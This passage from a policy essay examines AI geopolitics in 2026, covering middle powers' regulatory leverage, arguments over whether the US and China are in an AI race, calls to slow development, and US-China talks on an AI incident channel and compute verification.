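Middle powers have more leverage as customers and testers. Japan's guideline for government purchases calls for checks before a generative AI system is released and after major updates. It binds only suppliers to the government, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to submit and can't order changes.

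These results describe texts rather than practice, and the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete. The results still support part of Leicht's view. Schwab and colleagues point out that most of these governments already regulate the use of AI rather than its development, as he recommends. Outside the EU and South Korea, these governments have hardly tried to constrain frontier developers, so they have little regulation of that kind to abandon.

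### Whether it is a race

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, disputes the assumption behind all of these arguments that the United States and China are racing. He argues that there is no single finish line because they compete in several areas, including models, computing power, technical standards and the use of AI in machines and factories, and a lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. The United States could have the best models while China spreads cheaper ones around the world and puts more AI into its industry. Kahl calls the likely result an "asymmetric" bipolarity, so he still sees a contest between two countries.

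In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian institute oiip, Späth (2026) distinguishes two contests. He thinks the best models and the most computing power decide who wins the one between the United States and China. Other countries can get AI that is good enough without building a frontier model, so he advises them to choose and diversify their dependencies. His argument relies on what he calls the rubber-band dynamic, in which open models keep catching up with the frontier within months.

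That dynamic is hard to reconcile with his view of the two leaders. If everyone can have last spring's best model by the autumn, the leader is only a few months ahead. That lead would decide the contest only if the leader could use it to pull further ahead, perhaps by using AI to speed up its AI research, or to stop others from copying its models. Späth expects a growing fight over copying, and the outcome would greatly affect his advice to smaller countries.

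The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues for more than two centres of AI, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). In her view, one country's gain need not be another's loss, and middle powers in Europe and the Gulf can avoid being forced into the American or Chinese camp. The article also cites The Economist, which says that some domestic capacity would give middle powers more leverage over Washington and Beijing even if they still depended on foreign technology.

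Al Majalla offers a historical comparison for each side. Britain, France and several other countries built nuclear weapons during the Cold War without ending the dominance of the two superpowers. Before 1914, however, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships in a world with many great powers. Domestic capacity may well give middle powers more leverage, and a country that can choose between American and Chinese models gets better terms, but the companies that make those models still set the pace.

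The word "race" most accurately describes how governments behave. If the United States and China each refuse to slow down because the other might not, they are racing in the sense that affects the pace of AI development, even if there is no defined endpoint.

### The 2026 debate about slowing down

Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that in July, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories wanted the US government to help pace AI development. China had spent the year narrowing the gap and setting up a rival body for AI governance. In March, Leicht had already called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Threading the Needle*.

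The obvious objection to an American pause is that China might carry on. Epoch AI measured an average American lead of seven months, and a six-month pause would use up most of that if Chinese developers kept their usual pace. They might slow down, because some of their progress may come from copying American models. But an American president would have to count on that unless China agreed to slow down too.

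In July, sources told Reuters that the United States and China would hold AI talks in September as a follow-up to the May summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade negotiations. This may matter because it lets them bargain over AI safety and trade together. A deal that included more chips for China could speed up its developers.

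Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents. The next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents, with another round of talks in November. Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

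US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The channel could help in a crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone trains models. A common standard for testing before release might limit that speed if both countries enforced it.

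Xinhua's announcement names only the two countries. Other regions have been more active in the United Nations, where China is also trying to win support for its approach. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if Chinese standards spread through developing countries, American companies will face higher costs there. On this view, other regions matter because they decide whose rules to adopt, which gives both countries a reason to seek their support.

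Campaigners have also called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things AI must never do. Leicht doubts this will work, because the UN can't impose anything on a major power. The twenty-jurisdiction study found little national law for such an agreement to build on. It lists only one prohibition on helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and none on AI's offensive cyber capabilities, but it doesn't cover defence law.

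Middle powers could be more useful if Washington and Beijing ever agreed to slow down. Each would need a way to check the other's reports. Researchers are working on ways to verify how much computing power a training run used without revealing the model, and some of these depend on the hardware. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands help make that hardware, and the UK's AI Security Institute has experience testing frontier models.

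A new frontier laboratory in Europe or Asia would make an agreement to slow the race harder, because that laboratory would have to slow down too. Leicht notes that safety advocates have hesitated to support European frontier models for this reason. A government that wants both its own frontier developer and a slower race may have to choose between them.
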